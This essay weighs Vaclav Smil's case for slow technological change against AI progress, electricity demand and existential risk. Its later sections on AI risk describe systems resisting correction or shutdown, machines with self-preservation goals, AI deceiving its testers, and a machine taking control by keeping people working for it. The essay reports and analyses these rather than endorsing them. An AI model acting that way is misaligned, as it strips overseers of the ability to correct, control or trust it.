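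The reviewer takes much of his evidence from Smil's own case studies. Airships had carried passengers comfortably for years before the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Thirty-six people died, far fewer than in many other transport disasters, but newsreels showed the fire to the whole country. The reviewer concedes that better aeroplanes would have replaced airships anyway. Nuclear power is a stronger example, because political opposition and changes in regulation clearly held it back. He also cites the 1829 cartoon on the cover of *Invention and Innovation*, which mocks the idea of a vacuum tube running to Bengal. Nearly everything else the cartoonist ridiculed, including the aeroplane and the car, existed within a century.

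He adds that if useful technologies naturally improve by only 1 or 2 percent a year, obstructing them does even more harm, so Smil should worry more about excessive caution than about hype. This is a good point about policy. Smil would presumably reply that he is not against invention. He asks for a better balance between chasing breakthroughs and spreading what already works, which he thinks might help more people sooner.

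The social theory explains the growth rate of nuclear power, but not those of most technologies on Smil's list. Steam turbines improved by about 1.5 percent a year across the twentieth century, and most of that century came before the regulation that the reviewer blames. Batteries took 122 years to improve 12-fold, even though a company with a much better one could have made a fortune. Physics and the difficulty of engineering are more likely causes for technologies like these.

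If the reviewer is even partly right, though, Smil cannot treat 1 or 2 percent a year as a permanent limit. The reviewer's argument is also a problem for Kurzweil, who presents accelerating returns as a law. If frightened voters and cautious regulators could hold back nuclear power for decades, they could also hold back AI, and we cannot predict whether they will from trends in the price of computing.

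## What does the argument imply for AI transformation and AI risk?

Smil has been dismissive of AI for years, though his reasons have shifted. In *Conversation with a Visionary*, an undated UM Today interview apparently from before 2020, he argued that what people call AI is not intelligent. His example was a weeding machine that uses a huge store of images to tell weeds from seedlings. He said the same of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it "simply remembered every move". That is wrong, since Deep Blue won mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second. Smil said real AI would be a machine that got bored of fitting molecules to proteins and went off to read poetry, and he did not expect one "in anybody's lifetime". This definition could exclude even a machine that outperformed every living chemist.

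In his 2024 essay for Pictet, Smil judges AI by its results. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had written that AI "will save the world". Smil invites readers to list what would save the most lives and ask what AI will do about it in five or ten years. His own list is eliminating nuclear weapons, developing Africa's economies and ending malnutrition. He does not expect large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, to fundamentally change "society, crime, or politics".

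This works well as a reply to Andreessen, but it is much too hard a test of whether AI will transform the world, because electricity and the steam engine would have failed it too. Nuclear weapons persist because governments want them, and no invention changes that directly. People who predict an AI transformation claim that AI will change the economy and daily life at least as deeply as industrialization did, and much faster. That could happen even if nuclear weapons and hunger remained.

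### Fifty gigawatts

In a February 2026 webinar for Fundación Bankinter, a Spanish foundation, Smil discussed AI's demand for electricity. According to the foundation's summary, he cited scenarios in which the United States needs about 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, and the world about 100. A city of a million people in a rich country constantly uses roughly one gigawatt.

Running all year, 50 gigawatts would produce about 438 terawatt-hours (50 gigawatts × 8,760 hours). That would add about a tenth to the roughly 4,300 terawatt-hours the United States generates each year. It is also more than the 415 or so terawatt-hours that all the world's data centres used in 2024, according to The Skeptic's *Leaving aside the wonder and the doom*. The same article cites an International Energy Agency projection of about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. That increase equals about 60 gigawatts of constant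 demand, which matches Smil's world figure if the new capacity runs at about 60 percent on average.

Adding a tenth in four years requires growth of about 2.4 percent a year. American electricity use hardly grew for most of the past two decades, so utilities have little recent experience with growth, but it doubled in the 1960s. China's consumption rose by more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2024 alone. Growth on this scale is therefore physically possible, and the obstacles are mostly permits, power lines and opposition from neighbours. Smil seems to agree. In the summary he attributes China's speed to an authoritarian government that decides and executes, and adds that he would not want to live under one just to build faster.

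Goldman Sachs estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026).

Smil is most critical of the idea that small nuclear reactors will supply the power. According to the summary, he says the American demand would take "thousands" of 50-megawatt reactors, but 50 gigawatts divided by 50 megawatts is 1,000, and the world figure would need 2,000. The correction does little to strengthen the case for these reactors, since none was operating commercially in the West at the time. In Pictet's *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, he recalls first hearing about them in 1982. Restarting old plants helps only a little. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for twenty years, after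 a $1.6 billion refurbishment, but that reactor supplies about 835 megawatts, or about a sixtieth of the American demand.

He also thinks part of the demand is hype. He argues that forecasts more than a year or two ahead are speculative, partly because chips keep getting more efficient. If electricity is scarce, he would give priority to health care, including diagnosis and reducing medical errors, and then to cutting food waste. Less food waste would also help with malnutrition, which is on his list. He is noticeably more positive about AI here than in the Pictet essay, where he wondered whether it would do more than write rejection letters and draw cartoons in Picasso's style.

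### Fast proofs and slow steelworks

AI has become far more capable since Smil wrote that essay. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The microchip, which improved fastest among Smil's examples, never came close to that rate. The task length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

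Paid work shows a similar jump. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to its developer, Anthropic, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). AI has also solved some old problems that mathematicians had not. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), Scott Aaronson describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations are inherently hard.

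All of this is work that a machine can do on a computer, and none of it contradicts Smil's forecast about cement and steel. How much would very fast thinking speed up slow building? Smil does not put the question this way, but a simple formula gives an idea. If AI makes a share s of a process instant and leaves the rest as slow as before, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − s)

As an invented example, suppose a new steelworks takes ten years: three for design, permits and contracts, and seven for construction. If AI made those first three years of work instant, s (the share of time eliminated) would be 0.3. The steelworks would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is almost entirely thought. If AI made 99 percent of that work instant, the proof would take a hundredth of the time.

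AI might speed up the slow part by designing a process that needs a smaller plant, or by controlling robots that build day and night. But somebody would first have to manufacture those robots in large numbers, so the delay would shrink over years rather than vanish. For the next decade or so, the formula supports Smil's view on steel.

Smil's argument is weaker when applied to daily life, because so few people work in producing food and basic materials. In *How the World Really Works* he writes that only about 3 million Americans are directly engaged in producing food, and that less than 0.25 percent of China's population makes nearly a billion tons of steel a year. He complains that lawyers, economists and programmers are highly rewarded for work far removed from such things, but that is the kind of work AI is learning fastest. A society could lose or reorganize most of its office jobs while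 its cement kilns kept running, and the people affected would probably see that as a fundamental change.

Researchers who accept that AI is improving quickly still disagree about how soon such a change could come. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", call AI transformative but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expect a much more abrupt change. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update", they write that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

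Smil's view is closer to that of Kapoor and his colleagues, although they stress institutions more than physical equipment such as furnaces. His argument gives little reason to reject the other forecast, because it concerns research that needs chips and electricity but no new way of making steel. He would probably still call that forecast a quantitative fable, since nobody understands AI progress as well as demographers understand ageing, but unlike most of the forecasts he mocks, it predicts events in the very near future.

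### Has Smil answered the argument that AI could end civilization?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument for it starts with companies trying to build systems more capable than people at every intellectual task. Developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot simply write in the goals they want. Researchers call the difficulty of getting the goals right the alignment problem. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, because it could achieve little after being switched off. If it were also more capable than the people trying to stop it, it would probably win, and they would not get a second chance to correct it.

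Several researchers who make this case think the danger is near. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, warns of machines with their own "preservation goals" in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction*. In The Great Simplification's *Ep 203*, Nate Soares discusses the alignment problem and safety studies that have found increasingly deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, also on The Great Simplification (2026), wants a permanent ban and says that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects AI to surpass people in every area in about five years unless the world changes course.

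Smil came closest to answering warnings of this kind in 2005, when he responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) had argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy dates his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil. Smil's response appeared in *The Next 50 Years* (Smil, 2005), an article about sudden global disasters. He set out to calculate the likelihood of natural catastrophes, viral pandemics and transformational wars, but had no separate category for machines. He also wrote the article long before language models and the present evidence about how they behave.

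There is no known later answer from Smil. He treats AI only as an inflated promise in the last chapter of *How the World Really Works* and in the preface to *Speed*, where he discusses the singularity at length. He may never be asked, since The Walrus reports that he has stopped giving interviews to journalists. We can therefore only infer what his views imply about the risk.

### Can a slow world break quickly?

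The inertia Smil describes slows the building and replacement of large systems but not their destruction, so it does not rule out AI wrecking the world within a few years. Smil told Pictet that nuclear weapons brought the risk of a "truly global instant catastrophe", and the missiles for it already exist. A virus could also spread without any new heavy industry. An AI system could in principle do its damage through computer networks, laboratories and weapons that people have already built, or by persuading people to use them.

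Dependence on the four pillars makes the danger worse. If nearly 4 billion people depend on synthetic ammonia, an attacker who kept the ammonia plants shut for long enough could cause a famine without inventing anything. Inertia would then slow the survivors' recovery, because replacement plants take years to build.

Still, killing a great many people is far easier than killing everyone. Vermeer (2025) argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be hard to bring about. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, more than enough to continue the species. People have also recovered from terrible destruction in the past. Ben Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki took only about a decade to exceed their earlier populations.

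Smil's discussion of materials provides a better reply than either of these. AI runs on chips, power stations and cooling systems that people make and repair. A machine that destroyed industrial civilization would soon destroy itself, unless it first had robots able to run the whole supply chain. The slow growth of heavy industry suggests that such robots are some way off. This dependence on people is real protection against a patient machine that aims to survive, but not against a reckless one or a person who uses AI to make a pathogen. A machine also would not have to kill anyone to take permanent control if it could keep people working for it.

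### Do failed prophecies count against this one?

Smil's mockery of catastrophists suggests another reason for calm, which Landau-Taylor argues more fully. He traces the modern fear of technological doom to the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected bombers to wipe out European civilization in the next war. Later generations feared worldwide radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. In each case, Landau-Taylor argues, intellectuals described a disaster that was possible in principle, and then they or their popularizers jumped to the claim that it was coming soon. The public lost interest after twenty or thirty years.

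This record is a good reason to distrust vivid predictions with dates attached, but a weak reason to put the chance of disaster near zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. If Baldwin's bombers and the six later fears count as seven complete failures, the rule gives the next prophecy a one in nine chance, or 11 percent, of coming true. The rule is crude, since it treats a famine and a rogue machine as the same kind of event, but it would take 98 failures to bring the estimate down to 1 percent. The record also could not include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. This does not excuse the Ehrlichs' failed forecasts of famine, which many people would have survived to confirm.

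Unlike most of the older warnings, some warnings about AI come from the people building it. The Spectator Australia writes that no climate scientist ever claimed a one in four chance that everybody would be dead by 2040, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI going really badly at 25 percent. Going really badly is not the same as extinction, however. Builders know their machines better than outsiders do, but this does not make them good forecasters. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, popularized the idea of cobalt bombs that could poison the whole Earth, but Landau-Taylor writes that weather would have spread the fallout far too unevenly for that.

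Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. His strongest objection to the AI version is about timing. He thinks the elaborate forecasts rest on little more than a shared feeling among experts that superhuman AI is close, and he wrote in April 2026 that the technology did not seem especially near to destroying civilization. But METR's results and the freelance scores measure what AI can do, and they have improved quickly since then. They make it much more plausible that very capable AI will arrive soon. They are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would turn against people, and his demand for a complete argument on that question is still reasonable.

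### Room for a disaster without a precedent

Smil believes in discontinuities, so his argument allows for shocks. A 2009 review of his *Global Catastrophes and Trends* in American Scientist calls the previous fifty years exceptionally stable. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Smil concludes in the same book that purely natural catastrophes are a real but small risk. In *How the World Really Works* he describes the solar storm of 1859 and what a similar one would do to modern power grids, communications and payments. He complains that most governments deal badly with improbable but enormous dangers.

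His method is much less help with AI than this attitude is. He estimates rare risks mainly from how often they have happened, and a machine has never taken over the world. His usual measure, deaths per person per hour, can at least give a sense of scale. Forecasters often put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 percent, according to Vermeer's Scientific American article. Take 1 percent and spread it evenly over the 74 years from now until then:

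0.01 / (74 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per hour

This is about 250 times Smil's figure for terrorism in the United States, and close to the average American's risk of dying on the roads when that risk is spread over all hours, not just those spent in a car. Societies spend a great deal on road safety, even though no car crash could kill everyone.

The weak point of the argument is the 1 percent estimate. Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are much use to policymakers, and Smil would surely doubt it too. Forecasters can draw on evidence from past solar storms and pandemics, whereas anyone can make an imaginary danger look serious by multiplying a made-up probability by the world's population. Nuclear war between two nuclear powers has never happened, but Smil takes it seriously because people understand how it would happen. They understand some of the steps that could lead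 to an AI catastrophe, such as machines deceiving their testers, but can only guess at others.

Smil recommends precautions without first asking for exact odds. In the UM Today interview, he said the world was totally unprepared for any pandemic and probably always would be. He added, "But we could do a little bit more, right?" By the same reasoning, someone who found Yampolskiy's permanent ban absurd could still want independent testing of powerful AI systems and a reliable way to shut them down.
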